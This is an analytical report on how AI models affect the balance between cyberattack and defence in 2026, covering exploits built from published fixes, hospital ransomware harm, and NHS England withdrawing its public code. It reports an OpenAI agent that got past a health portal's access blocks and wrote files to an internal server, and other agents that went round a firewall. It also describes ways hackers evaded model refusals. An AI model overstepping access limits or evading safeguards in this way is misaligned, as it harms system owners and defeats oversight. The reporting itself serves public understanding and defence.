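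The other case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how to make a virus spread more easily. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through another company's AI platform, which used computers in the United States to give people in restricted regions access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator returned with new identities. The platform also passed any request that Claude refused to other models with looser safeguards. Its users could therefore still get an answer, though from a weaker model, and the gap in quality shrinks as open models improve.

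## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Equally good models do not help attackers and defenders equally, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find many flaws, write and distribute a fix for each, and get every fix installed. Suppose a hospital runs 50 programs, each with a 95% chance of receiving an urgent fix before anyone attacks. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 50 are fixed in time is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). Raising the chance for each program to 99% increases that to about 60%.

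Zhang adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems attackers are most likely to target. He also cites early expert polling published in 2025 that pointed to a growing consensus that AI may favour attackers in the short term. The polling predates Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so measurements from 2026 are better evidence.

Defenders have advantages too. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that most flaws are also of little value to attackers. Turning a flaw into a reliable attack on a well-protected product is so hard that in 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones. Many attackers get in without exploiting a flaw. According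 to Verizon figures that Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of breaches and by abusing login details in 22%. So if finding flaws cost a tenth as much, there would not be ten times as many attacks.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Attackers gain most clearly during the patch gap, the period between a fix being published and users installing it, because they can study the fix to find the flaw. Defenders used to have some time because few people had the expertise to do this. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

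Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models shorten the work of turning a fix into an attack. (An N-day is a flaw that its finder or the software's owner has already disclosed.) From 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, Mythos Preview built eight working attacks in about 12 hours. It finished the first in under an hour, but users would have waited another 18 days for the release containing the fix. Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model, built two with its safeguards switched off.

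Windows was harder because Microsoft keeps its source code private. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 fixes into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The other models produced none. Microsoft had rated one of the eight flaws as unlikely to be exploited, a judgement based on what human attackers can do.

Less than five months later, researchers at Epoch AI got similar results from an open-weight model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available on the day of each Firefox release. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. If a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer, including saved passwords. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took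 12 hours. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

| Study | Model | Target | Working attacks | Computing cost per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview (closed) | Firefox's code engine, 18 fixes | 8 | Not stated |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview (closed) | Windows, 21 fixes | 8 | About $2,000 |
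| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Complete Firefox browser, 6 releases | 6 | About $1,000 |

GLM-5.3's score of six out of six does not show that it is better at this than Mythos Preview. Xiao and colleagues assigned each fix separately, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes waiting for a release and start from whichever proved most useful. If a model succeeds with 8 fixes in 18, and a release contains five fixes of similar difficulty, the model has about a 95% chance of exploiting at least one.

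The $1,000 also excludes most of what Epoch AI spent on its Firefox work, which cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. A criminal group would have to do some of that preparation too, though only once. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

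Anthropic's tests have different limits. Xiao and colleagues ran Firefox's code engine without the rest of the browser's protections, and the Windows attacks are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. But Firefox and Windows are among the easier products to keep up to date, because they install most fixes automatically. Xiao and colleagues expect the danger to be greater for medical devices and industrial equipment, which owners update much more slowly.

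Software developers can shorten the gap without making their code private. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a security fix private until it is ready to ship, then delivering it quickly. Firefox and Chrome both now release weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

### What early access did for defenders

By 22 May, about six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. But that autumn, GLM-5.3 could still find ways to attack Firefox by using fixes that had not yet reached users.

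Outsiders can't check most of the 10,000 flaws, because software companies usually keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install the fix. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used public records instead. He followed 13 firms with early access to Mythos Preview: the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Other AI tools were improving at the same time, so Mosk compared the change at these firms with the change over the same months at firms without access.

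Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese technology firms. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing, and he could follow both groups until September 2026. He modelled the logarithm of one plus the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products each month. The coefficient for access was 0.784, and since e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage rose even faster.

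Most of the Chinese firms were much smaller, averaging less than one disclosure a month, and China regulates disclosure more tightly. When Mosk kept only the 27 technology firms he had identified by name, such as Huawei and Lenovo, the estimated increase was smaller, at about 90%.

Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including security companies, chip makers and banks. The coefficient was 0.339, a rise of about 40%. One likely reason this figure is smaller is that these firms could already use the best public American models, while the Chinese firms had weaker domestic ones. The other is that this comparison covered only the first two months, when the Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. Mosk had to end the comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June.

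The 40% estimate is much less certain, with a 95% range from a slight fall to a doubling. It is still the better guide for a British software supplier that already pays for a good public model and wants to know what restricted access would add at first.

More disclosures improve security only if they remove flaws that attackers would have used. Both before and after Glasswing's launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws newly disclosed each month within three months of disclosure. Total disclosures rose by at least two thirds, so the share exploited fell from about 1.7% to 1%. Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. But he also found no fall after the launch in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when they become public. Attackers had probably prepared most of those zero-days before the launch, so a benefit could appear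 later. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

Smaller software companies may have gained indirectly. Independent researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other companies outside China. Their reports on Glasswing code may have been declining already, so early access probably explains only part of the shift.

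### When repairs cannot keep up

Finding flaws faster helps only as far as people can deal with the results. Pesoli and colleagues split the work into stages and give the cost of each accepted fix as

(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

where *N* is the number of reports and π the share that describe genuine flaws. C_G is the cost of generating the reports, C_V of checking them, C_R of preparing fixes, and C_T of reviewing and releasing them. AI has so far cut C_G the most.

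Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces 100 vulnerability reports for $1,000 and that 40 are genuine. Checking each report takes two hours, preparing each fix takes five, and reviewing and releasing it takes three, all at $100 an hour. The total is $53,000, or $1,325 per fix. If the reports cost a tenth as much, the cost per fix falls by less than 2%. If the model's user instead spends the same $1,000 on 1,000 reports, handling them takes 5,200 hours instead of 520.

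Large companies can hire people to fix flaws, but volunteers maintain much open-source software. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to fix them. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) shows how far this work had got by 2 November:

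| Stage | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as genuine | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had fixed 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%. Maintainers may not have slowed down, because the May figure leaves out minor flaws and many of the November reports were recent. But fixes have not caught up with reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so maintainers have to check those themselves.

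Poor severity ratings add to the workload. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes at the time, while its detailed ledger listed 202. The security writer Bruce Schneier had similar doubts about the May figures. He complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details.

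Companies repairing their own code do better. Anthropic reports that business customers used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by an outside bug-buying programme, but he could measure only flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed. The extra disclosures came to about 470 a month across all 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found by May. Many of the rest may still be unrepaired, and attackers with a similar model could find them too.

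### The disclosures of October 2026

In October several serious flaws became public within about a week, and security staff began to call the month "Black October". The most important were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites. The pair, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in.

Defenders found these flaws with AI. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the security firm Calif built working attacks in early August, using both OpenAI's models and human expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently. Researchers had known of some of the underlying weaknesses since 2024 but had judged them too complex to exploit.

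The disclosure of critical flaws in PHP went badly. Technical details leaked well before the fix, and OpenAI's announcement that it had found the flaws drew far more attention to them, according to Sundararajan in *Black October*. Volunteers did much of the repair work. After the PHP project published fixes on 21 October, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in 45 minutes and millions by the next day. The UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff updated them.

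A single repair like this one involves many jobs. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists different fixed versions for four supported branches of PHP, and different packages for each major version of Linux. Organisations that had built PHP into ready-made software bundles had to rebuild those too, and some first had to wait for another supplier. PHP 8.1 and older had no official release with the fix, although the project published patches that skilled users could apply themselves.

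There were far fewer confirmed successful attacks than attempts. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports that attackers gained control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of them at an organisation linked to the US government. Wiz had not seen a complete successful attack in its own data. Each target needs its own version of the attack, which probably explains much of the difference. When Hacktron tested whether models could adapt the attack to a new target, frontier models did so in hours and the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

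Attackers also exploited flaws in Plex, a program for storing and streaming videos, to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Plex had published the fixes in early August, giving users more than two months to install them. Hacktron found no public reports of attackers exploiting another critical flaw, in GitLab's own software.

### Which models caused the harm

The best-documented attacks involved closed models. They include the break-in at Hugging Face, the largely automated intrusion of 2025, and the attack by the hacker who deceived Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, August 2026) describes a "recent run of cyberattacks by in-development frontier models", which developers had not released to anyone. Withholding a model's weights does not prevent this kind of harm.

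There is less public evidence against open-weight models. Researchers found that the August attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, but these agents are only the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and they can run on a closed model. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox were experiments and harmed nobody.

In many other cases, nobody knows what the attackers used. Researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall attackers' own servers, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Criminals were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed, so the timing alone is not evidence that AI was involved.

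These differences partly reflect who can observe misuse, since outsiders cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this makes open models the greater danger, because criminals can run teams of hacking agents in private. But his examples of attackers working this way come from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude, so they show that criminals want such help but not that they have already moved to open models.

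### Lambert's forecast

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He made a testable forecast that security incidents would increase as existing trends accelerated, not in a sudden jump. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed in the month or so after Z.ai published its weights.

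Lambert was answering strong warnings. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. In Interconnects that month, Lambert himself had called the threat to digital infrastructure far more tangible than earlier worries about open models, such as the fear that they would help people make biological weapons.

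On 30 October, Lambert conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software, and gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He saw only a thin line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. But Epoch AI's experiment did not change his mind, because an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a web page that uses it. He added that he is not a security expert.

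The October disclosures are compatible with the forecast, because defenders using closed models found the most serious flaws and the confirmed damage was limited. But the disclosures are evidence against taking "fine" to mean that little would change, since volunteers had to repair PHP in a hurry and a government took services offline. Astral Codex Ten takes a similar middle position, expecting criminals with open models to cause billions of dollars of damage but not a sudden catastrophe.

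The test has also been short, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Mosk found that for flaws in Chinese products that attackers are known to have exploited, the first public evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after disclosure. At that pace, attacks on flaws disclosed in September would often not become public until the following March.

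## How cyberattacks on health systems harm patients

A hospital still has patients in its beds and more arriving while engineers repair its computers, whereas a shop can close. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that this pressure makes hospital executives easier to extort. So the same attacker can do more harm at a hospital than at most businesses.

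The FBI warned in 2022 that hospitals often use medical devices for 10 to 30 years, longer than most software companies keep issuing fixes. Even when a fix exists, the device's manufacturer usually has to test it first, because a faulty update could change a drug dose or spoil a scan, and some changes need a regulator's approval. Intensive care depends most on such devices, and its ventilators, monitors, infusion pumps and dialysis machines are often all on the network.

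Many hospitals share suppliers, so a break-in at one supplier can stop blood tests or payments at all the hospitals it serves. Patients also cannot replace stolen medical records the way they can replace a stolen bank card. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hacker in Finland stole therapy notes from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide.

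### From a locked computer to an injured patient

Most of the attacks described here involved ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Straw and colleagues collected 316 kinds of harm to patients from 59 published studies and from posts on the discussion site Reddit. More than half came from Reddit, where the researchers could check that a post was relevant but not that it was true. The collection is therefore a good guide to how patients get hurt, but a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

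In a cyberattack, hospitals usually lose access to patient records first. Staff switch to paper and no longer see warnings about a patient's allergies or other medicines. At one hospital, if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Doctors whose chemotherapy software was down had to reconstruct doses from memory. Surgeons lost the scans that show which part of the spine to operate on.

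Test results slow down next. Laboratory staff may still be able to analyse samples, but they have to label them and report results by hand, and they make more mistakes with names and case numbers. One hospital worker described four-hour delays for troponin blood tests, which help diagnose heart attacks. Without a working blood bank, a trauma team may be unable to treat severe bleeding.

After a cyberattack, hospital managers often ask ambulances to go elsewhere. The delay is dangerous for stroke patients, for whom each minute matters. The danger is greater in rural areas, where the nearest hospital unaffected by an attack was four to seven times further away than in cities.

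Delays can also harm patients who don't need emergency care. A gap in a course of radiotherapy gives tumour cells time to grow back. At one cancer centre, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63% after an attack. One study found that 3.1% of hip-fracture patients developed pressure ulcers in hospital after an attack, compared with 2.1% before it.

It is hard to prove that an attack caused a particular death, because the patient was usually already ill. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after her ambulance had to bypass a hospital that was under attack. Prosecutors concluded that they could not show the delay had caused her death. Studies of many patients avoid this problem by comparing death rates.

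### Deaths among US Medicare patients

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) is the best such study. It uses claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Harm to patients was not an obvious result, because health economists have long argued that American hospitals overtreat patients, so a week of less treatment might have made little difference.

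In an earlier manuscript of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay listed 374 ransomware attacks on US health providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. For each attack, they compared patients who were in hospital when it began with patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks.

That comparison alone would be unfair, because the patients in hospital on any given day include more people with long stays, who tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore made the same comparison, for the same dates, at hospitals that were not under attack. If the gap in death rates was wider at the attacked hospitals, the extra deaths were probably due to the attacks. This assumes that attackers did not happen to choose weeks when patients were unusually ill, and the researchers found nothing about a hospital's patients that predicted when an attack would come.

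They used two comparison groups: similar hospitals in the same state but a different hospital market, and hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The table uses figures from the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate in hospital | Increase, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
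| Similar hospitals | 3.74% | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| Similar hospitals, leaving out the two largest attacks | 3.79% | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 |
| Hospitals attacked later, leaving out the two largest attacks | 3.65% | 1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 |

The first two rows give relative increases of 34% and 38%, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients in hospital when an attack began. Straw and colleagues report the researchers' estimate that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, which is about one death per attack. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients, older people with private Medicare plans, and anyone an ambulance took elsewhere. Neprash told NHPR (2023) that dying in hospital was still very unlikely, even during an attack.

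The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The ranges run from an increase of about a tenth to more than half. For one of the two comparisons, the range excludes zero only when the two largest attacks are included. The main increase was only 0.77 points in the earlier manuscript, which used a broader group of comparison hospitals.

McGlave and colleagues also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. One possible reason is that attacks delayed discharges, so some patients who would have died at home or in a hospice died in hospital instead. Another is that some patients who died in hospital would have died within weeks anyway. Either would make the loss of life smaller than the headline figure suggests, though the 30-day estimate may be too imprecise to show a real increase.

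Hospitals hit by cyberattacks treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. The number of emergency patients arriving by ambulance fell by 26%, and Medicare income from outpatient scans fell by 44%. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among the existing patients at those neighbouring hospitals.

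A study of one attack found that, at hospitals near the one attacked, the share of people with a cardiac arrest outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Cardiac arrests are rare at any one hospital, so a few patients could account for much of that change. The fall could be real even if a hospital's overall death rate barely changed, because cardiac arrests are too small a share of all patients to move that rate much.

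### Four attacks with different causes

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself through a flaw in Windows and affected more than 80 NHS hospitals, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. Hospitals diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports almost 20,000 cancelled appointments. The government later estimated the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring systems and data. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, although people often blame Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. The hospitals had not installed the fix that Microsoft had already published.

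*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the attack week, but found no difference in deaths. By contrast, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that the hospitals WannaCry affected scored about 7 points higher on a mortality index for 2017. An attack lasting a few days is unlikely to raise a whole year's deaths by that much. More plausibly, hospitals that fell behind on updates had other problems too.

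Ireland's health service, the HSE, lost its national systems to ransomware on 14 May 2021. An independent review for the HSE found that the attackers had been inside the network for eight weeks before they locked it. The attackers handed over the decryption key without payment after six days, but restoring nearly all the HSE's applications took until September because staff had to decrypt, clean and check each system before reconnecting it. Doctors later published the cases of five cancer patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted.

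In June 2024, a cyberattack hit Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for several London hospitals. The hospitals' own computers mostly worked, but doctors could not quickly get test results or match blood for transfusion. They used so much type O blood, which most patients can safely receive, that the country ran short. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death. King's College Hospital said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to the death.

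Change Healthcare, which UnitedHealth owns, handles insurance claims and payments for much of American health care. When attackers locked its systems in February 2024, pharmacies could not check patients' insurance and hospitals could not bill for their work. The American Hospital Association surveyed almost 1,000 hospitals, and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. The attackers also took data on about 193 million people. They used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, so hiding source code or withholding a model that finds software flaws would not have prevented the attack.

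### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on American hospitals have followed the same pattern. In May 2025 Kettering Health, which runs 14 hospitals in Ohio, cancelled planned procedures and worked without its electronic records for about two weeks. In February 2026 ransomware led the University of Mississippi Medical Center to take all its systems offline and close its 35 clinics. Its emergency departments stayed open, but it cancelled appointments, including chemotherapy, according to KIOS's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026). Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts cancelled chemotherapy and diverted ambulances that April, according to Boston 25 News' *Ambulances diverted, computers offline as Brockton Hospital deals with ‘cybersecurity incident’* (2026).

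On 26 October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only top-level trauma centre, noticed an intrusion at about 11:30 am. About 40 minutes later, it told staff to shut down and unplug their computers. It diverted ambulances and cancelled that day's clinics, but planned to reopen the clinics the next day, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026).

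Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in New Hampshire, began turning ambulances away on 9 November and was still doing so on 2 December. It also could not offer laboratory or radiology appointments or some major operations. *As Monadnock hospital grapples with ambulance diversion, Cheshire Medical feels the strain* (Keene Sentinel, 2026) reports that so many patients went to Cheshire Medical Center in nearby Keene that Cheshire asked ambulance crews to take less urgent cases elsewhere. Monadnock has described the cause only as "a cyber incident".

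Attackers have also hit companies that make medical devices. In March a group linked to Iran attacked Stryker, which makes surgical equipment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Boston Scientific Suffers Global Disruption After Cyber Incident*, the attackers wiped the company's own devices with Intune, a Microsoft tool for managing an organisation's computers. On 25 August a cyberattack stopped Boston Scientific, which makes heart devices, from processing and shipping orders. ITPro's *Everything we know about the Boston Scientific cyber attack so far* also lists Medtronic and Abbott among the year's victims. Neither report describes an injured patient, but a long stoppage could leave hospitals short of parts for operations.

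### How long hospitals stay exposed

Criminals can turn a published fix into an attack almost as quickly as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. A working exploit for a critical flaw in Gitea, a program for storing source code, appeared in public the day after its makers fixed the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Attackers adapted the exploit and stole organisations' code and login details.

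Fixes for medical devices take longer to reach hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance gives manufacturers a target of 60 days to fix a serious flaw, test the change and distribute it.

| Event | Documented time |
|---|---|
| A model builds an attack on Firefox from public fixes | 12 hours at the fastest |
| An exploit for Gitea appears in public | The day after the fix |
| Firefox and Chrome release updates | Every week |
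| WannaCry reaches NHS computers that still lack the fix | 59 days after the fix |
| A device manufacturer distributes a fix, under US guidance | Up to 60 days after learning of the flaw |

The machines that WannaCry infected had gone without the fix for at least 59 days, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly the average NHS computer gets an update. Hospitals' safety depended heavily on the attackers being slow. A hospital that took six weeks to install the fix in 2017 was safe when WannaCry arrived. If the attackers had needed only one day after the fix was released, the same hospital would have been exposed for 41 days.

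To compare the risks, suppose an attacker needs one day to build an exploit and then has a 1% chance per day of reaching a given unpatched machine. The 1% is invented for illustration. A browser updated after a week is exposed for six days and has a 6% chance of being attacked. A hospital computer patched after 59 days has a 44% chance. If a scanner's manufacturer takes 60 days to release a fix and the hospital takes another 30 to install it, the chance is 59%.

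Some machines are harder to attack than others. Many scanners and pumps are not reachable from the internet, so an attacker has to get into the hospital's network first. A hospital can also separate a device from the rest of the network while it waits for a fix.

### AI in attacks on health bodies

No investigator has publicly traced an attack on a hospital to an open-weight model. For most of the hospital attacks of 2026, the public does not know how the attackers got in. But several attacks on other health bodies, or on groups of organisations that included them, involved AI.

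The earliest clear case involved a closed model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and then to demand ransoms.

In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into a health system's website without a human attacker. On 18 June 2026, it breached the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent on research into public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked access to some of the data, the agent got around the restrictions, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and reported it to the Australian agency through a public mailbox on 10 September,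 84 days after it happened. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that the information accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

Agents from the same company also probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare two days later. A firewall blocked them, so they fetched the file they wanted from a test server. The research lab Transluce told Help Net Security that the file was already public (*OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website*, 2026). Neither incident harmed a patient, but an agent that writes files to a server while looking for an answer could do serious damage on a hospital network, even if nobody intended it.

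The closest case to an attack with an open-weight model comes from Taiwan. In November, the security company Acronis (2026) published an investigation of one hacker who ran 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. One target was a Taipei fire department system for patient care, which exposed heart readings, vital signs and ambulance video dating from 2018. The agents also took case records from the city's emergency dispatch system.

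The hacker used commercial AI models to build the infrastructure, but the models repeatedly refused to help find or exploit flaws. Chinese open models also refused. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, the hacker then turned to open-weight models on local machines, which were less effective and made many mistakes. The published accounts do not establish which model was used in the Taipei breach. The case still gives some support to both sides of the argument over publication, because refusals slowed the hacker down and downloadable models provided a way around them.

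Less skilled attackers can now use ready-made tools. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to find weaknesses in networks. Criminals had used it against health care and other sectors since at least August. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the advisory names no hospital as a confirmed victim.

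ARTEX sends its requests to outside models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Amazon's security team recorded what it thought were ARTEX agents searching for other people's keys to commercial models, so that the victims would be billed for later attacks. ARTEX's original repository disappeared from GitHub on 8 October, but copies remained in circulation. By early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, though they could not tell how many belonged to criminals.

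## The dispute over the NHS's public code

In spring 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, started hiding its source code because it feared AI-assisted attacks. Since 2017, UK public bodies have generally had to publish the code they write, to cut costs and let others improve it. NHS England kept its code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, so other organisations could build on it instead of paying for the same software again.

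### How the code went private

NHS England had begun to retreat from open source months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In December 2025 it removed the open-source policy pages from its websites without an announcement. A spokesperson called this a regular clean-up and said the policies had lapsed in 2021, when the technology unit NHSX merged into other NHS bodies. But according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025), someone working with NHS England said it removed the pages because it had security concerns and did not think it had the capacity to maintain open-source software.

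A warning from the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to Mythos, apparently prompted the closure. Its researchers used the model to find flaws in open-source software the NHS relies on, and Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, the lab's executive director, alerted NHS England. He said the flaws were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect services the public uses, according to pslhub (2026), a patient-safety website that summarised HSJ's reporting.

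On 29 April NHS England told its staff that every repository had to be private by default from 11 May. Teams had one week to request an exemption, which required "an explicit and exceptional need" and formal approval from an internal engineering board. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Digital Health News the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of new AI models.

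Outside counts of the missing repositories vary widely. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, put the number at nearly 200 by mid-May in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026). In *Open by Default After AI*, Kimmich and John (2026) cite counts from nearly 200 to more than 850 as of 17 May and note that the closure was only partial. An independent tracker of public-sector code has listed 1,287 repositories on its *NHS England* page, 371 of them active. If that total is about right, NHS England had closed between roughly 16% and 66% of its repositories. The counts may differ partly because some included inactive repositories and others did not.

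Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reports that at least 152 more repositories disappeared from four NHS-related organisations on GitHub between the start of September and 23 November, bringing the share withdrawn since May to about a third. They include code for vaccination, screening and primary care services, and code that analysts use to produce health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for public bodies to publish their code. Some of the missing repositories may have moved or closed for unrelated reasons. A third by November seems inconsistent with the count of 850 in May, unless that count covered more organisations or NHS England later reopened some repositories.

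Eden made a freedom-of-information request in May for the reasons behind the policy and was still waiting for an answer in September. In late November, Näder saw no sign that NHS England had reversed the policy.

### The argument for closing

NHS England has explained its reasons only briefly, but they make a serious argument. An AI model can search all of hundreds of dull repositories for a single mistake, which a human attacker has little reason to do.

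The British government has since shown that finding weaknesses in public code with AI is cheap. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre brought together staff from nine public organisations every week for a month to scan their public repositories with leading AI models. The centre reports in *When AI Leaves the Lab* that the staff found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The worst could have let an attacker get past a login or run commands on a government system. The fees exclude staff time, and some of the weaknesses were already known, but a criminal group could have paid for the same scan.

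NHS England also worried about what a model could reveal by combining information from several repositories. It told staff that public code can reveal design decisions, configuration details and other context. For example, one repository might show how a booking service requests a patient's record, another which login software the records system uses, and a third how staff accounts get their permissions. None would help an attacker much alone, but together they could reveal a way in. The government's teams found that models could trace a vulnerability from one service into another, which traditional scanning tools cannot do.

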